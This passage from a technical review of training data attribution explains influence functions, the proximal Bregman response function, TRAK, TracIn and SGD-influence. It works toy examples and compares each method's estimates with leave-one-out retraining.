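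Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and corrects the curvature along each one by measuring the average squared gradient. CG, LiSSA, K-FAC and EK-FAC all make the calculation feasible by giving up some precision, but they don't affect whether the derivation's assumptions about the optimum hold.

### Retraining tests on deep networks

Koh and Liang's network had only about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether Koh and Liang's result extended to larger networks. For each chosen test example, they calculated influences, removed highly ranked training examples one at a time, and retrained briefly from the trained parameters.

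"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first tests the estimates on the Iris data set of flower measurements, where a network can be small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, it compares the predicted effect of removing each of the top 16.6% of training examples with the effect measured by retraining. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the largest curvature in the Hessian rose. In a deeper network, increasing weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 partly reversed the drop, raising the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic solver made only a marginal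 difference, so the solver was not the main problem on Iris.

On larger image classifiers they used the 40 most influential training images for each test image. These are the Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
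| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The correlations are highest for the small networks, but the pattern is less consistent than the Iris results suggest. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks had higher correlations without weight decay, and ResNet18 had a higher correlation than the shallower VGG networks on MNIST. Each correlation also depends on a single test image. For LeNet on MNIST, switching to a test image with a median loss reduced the correlation from 0.83 to 0.28.

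The accuracy of the estimates also depends on which training examples are tested. For the small network on a tenth of MNIST, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential images but poor for images around the 30th percentile of influence. Testing only the most influential examples therefore makes the method appear more accurate than it is on ordinary examples.

In Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the correlations were below 0.15 for two test images and a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images. But when they trained the same model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one image among 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by nearly that much, so the retraining results mostly reflected unfinished training rather than the effect of removing an image.

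Their conclusion that influence functions are fragile in deep learning prompted others to re-examine the tests. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reviewed the experiments, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption, and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

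Bae, Ng and colleagues had given a more detailed reply in 2022, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They connected retraining to the influence estimate through a chain of optimisation problems, each slightly different from the one before.

Write $\theta_0$ for the initial parameters, $\hat\theta$ for the trained ones, which may not have converged, and $\hat y_i = y_i(\hat\theta)$ for the trained model's outputs. The chain for removing $z$ is:

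| Problem | Objective to minimise | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | $J(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta)$ | $\theta_0$ |
| Warm-start retraining | $J(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta)$ | $\hat\theta$ |
| Proximal retraining | $J(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ |
| PBRF | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\hat y_i\big) - \frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ |
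| Linearised PBRF | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i^{\mathrm{quad}}\big(y_i^{\mathrm{lin}}(\theta),\hat y_i\big) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)^\top\theta + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ | $\hat\theta$ |

PBRF stands for proximal Bregman response function. Its first term uses the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y, \hat y_i) = L_i(y) - L_i(\hat y_i) - \nabla L_i(\hat y_i)^\top (y - \hat y_i),$$

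which is the amount by which the loss at $y$ exceeds its tangent at $\hat y_i$. For squared error this is just $(y - \hat y_i)^2$, so the model trains on its own earlier predictions instead of the real labels. In words, the PBRF is the result of removing an example's contribution while keeping the predictions and parameters close to those of the trained model.

The distance between each problem's solution and the next gives one part of the total discrepancy:

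1. The warm-start gap separates cold-start from warm-start retraining. Suppose $z$ is the only example that affects a parameter $\theta_2$, which starts at 0, and training on $z$ moves it to 3. Without $z$, a cold start leaves $\theta_2$ at 0. A warm start leaves it at 3, because nothing in the remaining data pushes it back.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises any move away from $\hat\theta$.
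3. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. Retraining on the real labels would then finish the job as well as remove $z$. In the PBRF, $\hat\theta$ is already optimal until we remove something, because every divergence is zero there and none can be negative.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the network's outputs with their tangents at $\hat\theta$, the loss with a quadratic, and the removed example's loss with a straight line.
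5. The solver error is what remains between the exact solution of the linearised problem and the output of LiSSA or another solver.

We can check that the chain ends at the influence function. In the linearised problem, the divergences add up to $\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top G\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

$$(G + \lambda I)(\theta - \hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta),$$

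and solving for $\theta - \hat\theta$ gives the damped Gauss-Newton estimate exactly.

In the toy problem, suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stops early, at $\theta = 6$ instead of 5. Warm-start retraining without the 9 ends at 3, a change of −3. Of this, −1 comes from finishing the training (6 to 5) and −2 from the shift in the optimum (5 to 3). Without damping, the PBRF minimises $(\theta-6)^2 - \tfrac13(\theta-9)^2$, which gives 4.5, a change of −1.5. The influence function gives −1. The PBRF excludes the effect of the extra training, but its change still differs from the −2 shift in the optimum.

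### How large the gaps are

To measure the gaps, Bae and colleagues trained each network once. Then, for each of 20 random training examples, they deleted that example and solved the problems in the chain. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest, and for most networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

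For logistic regression, where the gaps are close to zero, influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining. For a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, it was 0.032. The same kind of estimate had a correlation of 0.974 with the PBRF. Results on a tenth of MNIST followed the same pattern (Pearson first, then Spearman):

| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
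|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With 20 points, unrelated quantities will show a correlation of at least 0.44 in either direction about one time in twenty. Most of the cold-start correlations are therefore indistinguishable from zero. The two larger ones have opposite signs and rank correlations near zero, so a few extreme points probably produced them. The PBRF correlations are far too high to be chance. However, LeNet's correlation of 0.93 comes with a Spearman correlation of only 0.52, which suggests that the estimates match a few large effects well but order the rest poorly.

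These numbers are much worse than those in the earlier study, where LeNet reached 0.83 on MNIST after warm-start retraining. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues picked the most influential examples, while Bae and colleagues picked random ones. Basu and colleagues also found that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar parameters and correlations, whereas Bae and colleagues found a large warm-start gap. The size of the gap probably depends on the network and on how strongly regularisation constrains the solution.

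When Bae and colleagues varied one MLP on MNIST, weight decay reduced every part of the discrepancy, in line with the earlier finding. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and extra width reduced the linearisation error because wider networks behave more linearly. Depth had no strong effect, which contradicts the earlier result. Bae and colleagues also traced Koh and Liang's report that LiSSA was more accurate than CG to software that used different damping for the two solvers.

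### Is the PBRF the right target?

The PBRF gives influence estimates a definite target, and a developer can compute it for a few examples to check a new solver or curvature approximation. However, the two agree partly because the PBRF starts from the same model and includes the same damping as the estimate, and a large enough $\lambda$ pulls both towards no change. In the MLP experiment, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. More damping can therefore make an estimate match the PBRF better while moving the PBRF further from retraining.

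Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of extra training is a nuisance, and that influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining where they exclude it. This is a fair criticism of their comparison, in which even the cold-start runs were 1.5 times as long as the original run. It is a weaker criticism of the LOO effect, whose definition doesn't require longer training. One way to correct for extra training is to continue training from $\hat\theta$ twice, once with the example and once without, and subtract one result from the other. When they did this on MNIST, the Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73, so a good part of the mismatch with warm-start retraining arose because the original run had not finished training.

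Subtraction does not reduce the warm-start gap. In the example with $\theta_2$, the trained model fits $z$ perfectly, so the gradient of the loss on $z$ is zero. The influence function and the PBRF therefore both give an effect of zero, although a model trained from scratch without $z$ would have $\theta_2 = 0$ instead of 3. Large networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly, so this is a concern when an example is the only source of something the model has learned.

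Whether this matters depends on the use. The PBRF can help find wrong labels, which usually conflict with what the model learned from the rest of the data. But a publisher who wants to know how a model would behave if its developer had never trained on a certain book needs the retraining effect, and a precise estimate of the PBRF does not provide that effect.

### TRAK and random projection

Park and colleagues later tested estimates with the LDS, averaging five models per subset, instead of comparing each estimate with one retrained model. Their method, TRAK, also averages its scores over several models, so its target is closer to the average effect than to the effect on one particular network.

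TRAK turns the network into a logistic regression. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class, and take $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the output. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, the same as in logistic regression. If we replace $f$ with its tangent at the trained parameters, the network becomes a linear model whose features are the gradients $g_i = \nabla f(z_i, \hat\theta)$. TRAK proceeds in five steps:

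1. Compute these gradients for all training examples and for the test example.
2. Multiply each one by the same random matrix to shorten it from $d$ numbers, one per parameter, to a much smaller number $k$. Call the results $\phi_i$.
3. Apply a simplified Newton step for logistic regression. With the sign convention used here, the estimated effect is $-(1-p_i)\,\phi_{\mathrm{test}}^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients.
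4. Repeat with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for each prediction.

The first step ignores the network's curvature, as the Gauss-Newton matrix does. Projection leaves a $k \times k$ matrix that takes little compute to invert, but it loses the information in the directions it discards. The third step omits the leverage correction $1/(1-h)$ because Park and colleagues found it had little effect on their results.

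Training to convergence mattered less than the derivation suggests. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's LDS was 0.308 with models trained for 25 epochs and 0.265 with ten, but only 0.100 with one. A hundred checkpoints from five training runs gave 0.329, close to the 0.355 from a hundred separate runs (both with a larger $k$).

Individual scores are less reliable. Park and colleagues compared them with scores fitted directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. The rank correlation was weak for TRAK with 100 models (0.26) and near zero for Koh and Liang's influence functions (0.03).

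### Rankings with the wrong magnitudes

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou et al., 2026) explains how TRAK's scores can be inaccurate and still useful. It compares the scores with the optimum effect in two extreme cases, where the test example is identical to the training example and where it is independent of all the training data. Removing a training example should affect the model's output on that same example much more than on an unrelated one.

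Their main results give the order of magnitude of each quantity, ignoring logarithms and similar small factors. The vector $\beta^*$ contains the parameters of the model that generated the data, and they expect its length to be well above 1.

| Quantity | Same example | Unrelated example |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n$ |
| Error from linearising | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n$ |
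| Error from the Newton step | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n^{3/2}$ | $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n^{3/2}$ |
| TRAK score after projection | $\frac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{d}$ | $\frac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert}{n}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$ |

The Newton step adds very little error when it includes the leverage correction, as it does in their analysis. Linearising adds an error as large as the effect itself, so the magnitudes are wrong and the exact ranking can change. But the error for unrelated examples is small in absolute terms, and the gap between strong and weak influences survives. (The 2022 paper's tiny linearisation errors measure something else, the distance to the PBRF rather than to the retrained optimum.)

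Projection can close the gap between an example's score on itself and its scores on other examples. The diagonal entries of the matrix $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$, which are the leverages in ordinary least squares, average $k/n$, while a typical off-diagonal entry has magnitude about $\sqrt k/n$. Reducing $k$ therefore shrinks an example's score on itself faster than its other scores. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK needs $k$ to be much larger than $d/\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ to keep the two kinds of score distinct.

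They tested this on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They used a strict measure of separation, the 5th percentile of same-example effects divided by the 95th percentile of unrelated ones, so a ratio above 1 means almost no overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearising, even though linearising overestimated the same-example effects by 60% to 80%. It fell to 1.11 with $k$ at half the number of parameters, 0.89 at a quarter, and 0.42 at a tenth. Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results.

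The proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples and a well-behaved Hessian near the optimum, which excludes most of the networks where the warm-start gap is a problem. Real uses of TRAK also project to a much smaller fraction of the original dimension than the simulations do. For a network with a million parameters, $k = 4{,}000$ is 0.4% of $d$. The separation would then require $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ to be well above 250, and nobody knows the true parameter vector for real photographs or text.

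Some direct evidence suggests that TRAK's highest scores remain meaningful at that scale. Park and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch ten times. The model's similarity score between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 examples that the model placed closest to the pair.

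## What does a sum over checkpoints measure?

Influence functions describe a model at an optimum, which neural networks rarely reach. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the problem by studying the training run instead of its endpoint. Their method, TracIn, follows the loss on one test example through training and assigns each change to the training example that the model was learning from at the time. (Many later papers cite the work as Pruthi et al., after its first author, Garima Pruthi.)

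### Assigning each step to an example

Suppose SGD uses one training example per step. Write $z_k$ for the example at step $k$ and $z'$ for the test example. The idealised score of a training example $z$ is the total fall in test loss over the steps that used it:

$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{k:\,z_k = z} \big[\ell(z', \theta_k) - \ell(z', \theta_{k+1})\big].$$

A positive score means that the test loss fell on those steps, and a negative one that it rose. Every step belongs to exactly one training example, so if we add up the scores of all the examples, the intermediate losses cancel. With $T$ steps in total, this leaves

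$$\sum_{z} \mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \ell(z', \theta_0) - \ell(z', \theta_T).$$

TracIn's central lemma is that its scores divide the whole fall in test loss among the training examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients, which divides a model's prediction among the features of its input.

In the toy run, $\theta$ starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 2, then 4, then 9. If the test example is 5, the parameter goes from 0 to 1, then 2.5, then 5.75, and the test loss $(\theta - 5)^2$ falls from 25 to 16, then 6.25, then 0.5625. The idealised scores are therefore 9 for the 2, 9.75 for the 4 and 5.6875 for the 9. They add up to 24.4375, the total fall in test loss.

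Computing these scores directly means measuring the test loss before and after every step, so we would have to choose the test examples before training starts. Garima and colleagues replace the exact change with a first-order approximation, the test gradient times the change in parameters. An SGD step changes the parameters by $-\eta_k \nabla\ell(z_k, \theta_k)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{k:\,z_k = z} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(z', \theta_k)^\top \nabla\ell(z, \theta_k).$$

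The error in each term grows with the square of the step's length. In the toy run, the steps are 1, 1.5 and 3.25 long, and the approximate scores of 10, 12 and 16.25 are each too large by exactly the square of the step length. Real training uses much smaller steps relative to the curvature, so the approximation is usually far more accurate than in the toy run.

Real training also averages the gradients of a minibatch of $b$ examples at each step. The idealised score has no obvious extension to this case, because all the members of the batch cause a single change in loss together. The first-order approximation does extend, since it is a sum with one term per member. Each example receives its own term,

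$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{k:\,z \in B_k} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(z', \theta_k)^\top \nabla\ell(z, \theta_k),$$

where $B_k$ is the batch at step $k$.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, later gave this division a firmer basis. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a payoff among players by giving each a weighted average of what they add to every possible group of the others. It is the only rule that meets a certain set of fairness conditions. They treated each training step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch and the payoff is the change in test loss. With the first-order approximation, the Shapley values equal TracIn's terms. The approximation's relative error was generally below 10% when they trained the language model GPT-2.

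### From every step to a few checkpoints

Even the approximate formula requires the parameters at every step, and a long run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. Garima and colleagues therefore use the checkpoints that engineers already save. With $m$ checkpoints $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_m}$, the practical score is

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(z', \theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla\ell(z, \theta_{t_i}).$$

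The factor $1/b$ has disappeared, but it is the same for every example and doesn't affect their order. The formula relies on several assumptions about the run:

1. Each step is small enough for the first-order approximation.
2. The learning rate stays constant at $\eta_i$ between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$.
3. The model visits each training example exactly once between checkpoints. Saving checkpoints at the end of each epoch satisfies this. Garima and colleagues need it only for the scores to add up approximately to the total fall in loss.
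4. The gradients at the next checkpoint are close to the gradients at the moment of the visit.
5. The optimiser is plain SGD.

The fourth assumption is doubtful early in training, when a model changes a lot within one epoch. If the model has learned an example well by the next checkpoint, the example's gradient at that checkpoint will be much smaller than it was when the model trained on it.

The fifth assumption, that training uses plain SGD, is false for most language models, whose developers usually train with Adam or AdamW. These optimisers divide each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. If one parameter's gradients are typically a hundred times larger than another's, SGD moves it about a hundred times as far, while Adam moves both by similar amounts. For a model trained with Adam, the plain dot product therefore gives the parameter with larger gradients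 far too much weight. Adam also averages past gradients into each update, so an example keeps affecting updates for a while after the step that used it.

Garima and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for a step must change with the optimiser, but they expect TracInCP to keep the same form. Evidence is mixed on whether accounting for the optimiser improves attribution. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted an unrolling method to AdamW and improved its rank correlation with retraining in every setting they tried, for example from 0.37 to 0.73 on GPT-2. They did not run the same comparison for TracIn. Schioppa and colleagues tested a version of TracIn with gradients rescaled for Adam on the language model BERT, and it predicted changes in loss less well than the plain version.

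TracIn uses only gradients, so it doesn't require a converged model, a convex loss or an inverted Hessian. The dot products between gradients can take little computation. In a fully connected layer, the gradients are outer products, a structure K-FAC also uses, so the dot product of two gradients equals the product of two much shorter dot products. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of length 1,000 replace one of length a million.

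### Why the scores are not leave-one-out effects

If we skip the step on the 4 in the toy run, the parameter goes from 1 straight to 5, and the final test loss is 0 instead of 0.5625. The same-run effect of the 4 is −0.5625, so the model would have been better without it. Yet the 4 has the highest idealised score of the three examples, 9.75. The 2 has a score of 9 and a same-run effect of −0.3125. The two numbers agree only for the 9, at 5.6875, because the run ends immediately after that step.

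Part of the disagreement arises because later steps partly offset a removal. Without the 4, $\theta$ is 1.5 lower when the step on the 9 begins. That step moves $\theta$ halfway to 9 from its starting point, so the difference between the runs with and without the 4 shrinks to 0.75. TracIn's score for the 4 includes the full improvement from its own step, even though the next step would have made up some of the difference if the 4 had been removed.

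The rest comes from the test gradient. When the model trained on the 4, $\theta$ was at 1, and increasing it reduced the test loss. By the end of the run $\theta$ had passed 5, and increasing it further increased the test loss. A LOO effect concerns the final model, so estimating it requires the test gradient at the end of training, but TracIn uses the test gradient at each visit. Smaller steps would make the first-order approximation more accurate, but they would not remove either difference.

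Schioppa and colleagues make the first point in general form. TracIn is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't affect its value. The order of training does affect the individual terms, because it determines the model's parameters at each step. But TracIn counts an early term in the same way as a late one, although an early change has many more steps in which to grow or fade. Suppose we alter the training loss at a single step $t$. TracIn's estimate of the change in the final parameters then has one term, for step $t$. In reality, every later step starts from different parameters and so has a different gradient, and each of these differences should contribute a further term.

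They derive the missing contribution, which depends on the Hessians at the later steps, and test how much it matters by retraining BERT with SGD on a slightly altered loss. They compare the actual change in parameters with the predictions of TracIn's formula and the corrected one. TracIn's formula has the larger error for every alteration except the smallest, an extra weight of 0.0001. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), which uses trajectory scores to select training data, acknowledges the same omission and gives the computation required as the reason.

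Under the Shapley interpretation, the scores still do not measure the effect of removing an example. The payoff at each step is the change in loss when only some members of the batch contribute to the update, always starting from the parameters of the real run. A fair division of the loss reduction at each step may therefore poorly predict what would have happened if an example had been missing from the start.

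### The argument from near-copies

Garima and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because they argue that the LOO effect is itself a poor measure of influence when the training data contains copies or near-copies of an example. Deleting one copy probably changes nothing, although the copies together may have a large effect.

Suppose the training set consists of two copies of the number 5, with the same test example, starting point and learning rate as before. Training moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2.5 and then to 3.75, and the test loss falls from 25 to 6.25 and then to 1.5625. The idealised scores are 18.75 for the first copy and 4.6875 for the second, which add up to the whole fall of 23.4375. Each copy's same-run effect is only 4.6875, because training on the other copy alone still lowers the loss to 6.25. The two same-run effects therefore add up to 9.375, which is 40% of the whole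 fall.

The LOO effect does have this weakness, but the argument does not show that TracIn measures the joint effect of a group. In this example the scores add up to the effect of removing both copies only because the copies are the entire training set. In the run on 2, 4 and 9, the scores of the 2 and the 4 add up to 18.75, but if we remove both, the run moves from 0 to 4.5 and ends with a test loss of 0.25, slightly better than the original 0.5625. To measure what a set of near-copies contributes, we would have to remove all of them and retrain, or estimate the result.

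There is also a case for letting copies reduce each other's influence. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give the example of an early training text about quantum computing. The text makes little difference to the final model if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned the same material anyway, but it makes more difference if none follow. They want an influence estimate to reflect this because they are asking about the final model.

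The choice therefore depends on what we want to know. TracIn suits questions about how a particular run went, such as which examples were in use when the model improved on a test question, and at what stage. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* found in its GPT-2 experiments that general text contributed most early in training, whatever the test material, and that text related to the test material became more important later. About 16% of the Pile, a large collection of training text, had negative scores, and removing that text made training converge faster and improved the model. This is good evidence that the scores can identify harmful data in bulk. But they are not enough to answer the publisher's question about a model that never saw a certain book, because that requires an estimate that follows the effects of removing the book to the end of training.

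### What the original experiments tested

Garima and colleagues evaluated TracIn mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-56 image classifier on CIFAR-10, then changed the label of 10% of the training images, each to the incorrect class to which the model gave the highest probability. Training on the altered data reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, which is each image's TracIn score for its effect on its own loss, and counted how many altered images appeared near the top.

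TracInCP placed more than 80% of the 5,000 mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking of the 50,000 training images. Influence functions and a third method, representer point selection, each placed less than 50% there, and a random order would place about 20%. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other methods. All three methods used only the network's last layer, because inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation, so the comparison is weak evidence about influence functions on a full network. On MNIST, where the researchers could apply TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters, TracIn again found more of the wrong labels.

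A high self-influence score does not have to predict a LOO effect to be useful here. When the training and test examples are the same, the score at each checkpoint becomes

$$\eta_i\, \lVert \nabla\ell(z, \theta_{t_i}) \rVert^2,$$

which is the squared length of the example's gradient times the learning rate. An image with a wrong label tends to have a high loss and a long gradient for much of training, because the rest of the data contradicts it. The ranking therefore identifies images that the model found hard to fit. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for data attribution, point out what happens if we divide each gradient by its length before taking the dot product. Every example then has a self-influence of exactly 1, and the ranking is no better than chance.

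Their benchmark also shows that a method can do well at finding wrong labels and badly at predicting LOO effects. They trained a small network on 5,000 MNIST images and then retrained it 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. No method they tested, including TracInCP, predicted the LOO effects well, though noise in the retrained models may partly explain this. Most of the methods did better than chance at finding wrong labels on this network, but only TRAK did so on a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

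Garima and colleagues also checked the first-order approximation directly. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST and chose 100 random test images. For each training step and test image, they compared the actual change in loss with the change the formula predicted for the whole minibatch. The Pearson correlation was 0.978.

This result supports the claim that small steps make the approximation accurate. But the test compares two descriptions of the same step in the same run, without removing an example or checking how the formula divides a batch's effect among its examples. In the toy run, the idealised scores have no approximation error, yet two of the three have the wrong sign as estimates of the leave-one-out effect.

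### Which checkpoints to use

The choice of checkpoints can change the ranking considerably. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 30th checkpoint was better at exposing mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th exposed more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more where it falls faster. They advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full every-step TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did, and adding checkpoints improved the match.

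*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows this advice. It uses three checkpoints, chosen where the loss on held-out data drops substantially, and only the gradients of the final layer. Other researchers save computation by using only the last checkpoint, which Schioppa and colleagues describe as common practice. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does this and labels the results TracIn, although the single-checkpoint calculation has its own name, Grad-Dot.

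A score computed from only the last checkpoint no longer describes the training run. If training has reached a stationary point and there is no regularisation, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. The scores for any test example then also sum to zero, however far its loss fell during training, so the lemma no longer holds even approximately. In the toy run, which stops at 5.75, the last-checkpoint scores are 2.81 for the 2, 1.31 for the 4 and −2.44 for the 9, each with the opposite sign to the example's same-run effect.

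These numbers measure how the test loss would respond to one more small step on each example. Another step towards 9 would move $\theta$ further above 5, so the 9 has a negative score. Garima and colleagues suggest a similar reading of TracInCP in general, as the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. This reading makes it possible to score an example that was never in the training set, whose LOO effect is zero by definition.

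The last checkpoint may be the right choice for someone deciding what to train on next. Schioppa and colleagues continued training BERT from a saved checkpoint with one example given slightly less weight. TracIn scores from that checkpoint alone predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few steps, and using three checkpoints, selected according to the original advice, did not improve the predictions. The experiment measured the effect of further training from that checkpoint, and gradients from earlier in the run are not directly relevant to that effect.

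## What must a trajectory method track to estimate leave-one-out effects?

TracIn measures the immediate effect of each training step. A same-run effect also depends on the later steps, which can shrink or enlarge the difference made by removing an example. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) showed how to track that difference to the end of training.

### Two runs that differ by one example

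Suppose two runs of SGD start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order. One trains on all the data and has parameters $\theta_t$ before step $t$. The other skips the example $z$ whenever it comes up, without replacing it, and has parameters $\theta'_t$ before the same step. Hara and colleagues call the difference $\delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ the SGD-influence of $z$. At the end of training, this difference is the same-run effect on the parameters.

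Suppose $z$ occurs only once, at step $s$, in a batch of $b$ examples. The runs are identical until then. At step $s$ the second run misses one gradient, which leaves a difference of

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s).$$

After that, both runs train on the same examples again, but they compute the gradients at different parameters. If $L_t$ is the average loss on batch $t$, then

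$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t\big[\nabla L_t(\theta'_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big].$$

We don't know $\theta'_t$, because finding it would mean training without $z$. But while the two runs stay close together, the difference between the gradients is approximately $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $\theta_t$. This gives a recursion that uses only the original run:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t.$$

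Applying it at every step after $s$ gives the solution

$$\delta_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s).$$

In the toy run on 2, 4 and 9, skipping the step on the 4 initially lowers $\theta$ by 1.5. Each later step multiplies the change by $1 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, and only one step follows, so the final change is −0.75. Skipping the step on the 2 initially lowers $\theta$ by 1, and the two later steps shrink that change to −0.25. Both results are exact because the loss is quadratic.

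In a real network, the factors can differ greatly between directions. Each step multiplies the difference along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1 - \eta c$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, after 1,000 steps the difference shrinks to 0.004% of its original size if the curvature is 1, stays the same if the curvature is 0, and grows to 2.7 times its original size if the curvature is −0.1. An example's effect on the final model can therefore be much smaller or larger than its immediate effect.

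If training passes over the data several times, Hara and colleagues compute this product for each visit to $z$ and add the results. Suppose the toy run continues for a second epoch in the same order. It then ends at 6.47 with the 9 and at 3.13 without it, a change of −3.34. The formula gives −0.41 for the first visit and −2.53 for the second. The total, −2.94, is 12% too small because the formula halves the first visit's contribution at the second step on the 9, which doesn't occur in a run without the 9. The influence function makes a similar error when it leaves the removed example's curvature in the Hessian. With large batches the error is usually small, because one example contributes little to each $H_t$.

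Theorem 2 of Schioppa and colleagues gives the same estimate as a sum. Written for a removal, with $\delta_t$ now standing for the first-order estimate, it is

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t<T} \eta_t H_t\,\delta_t.$$

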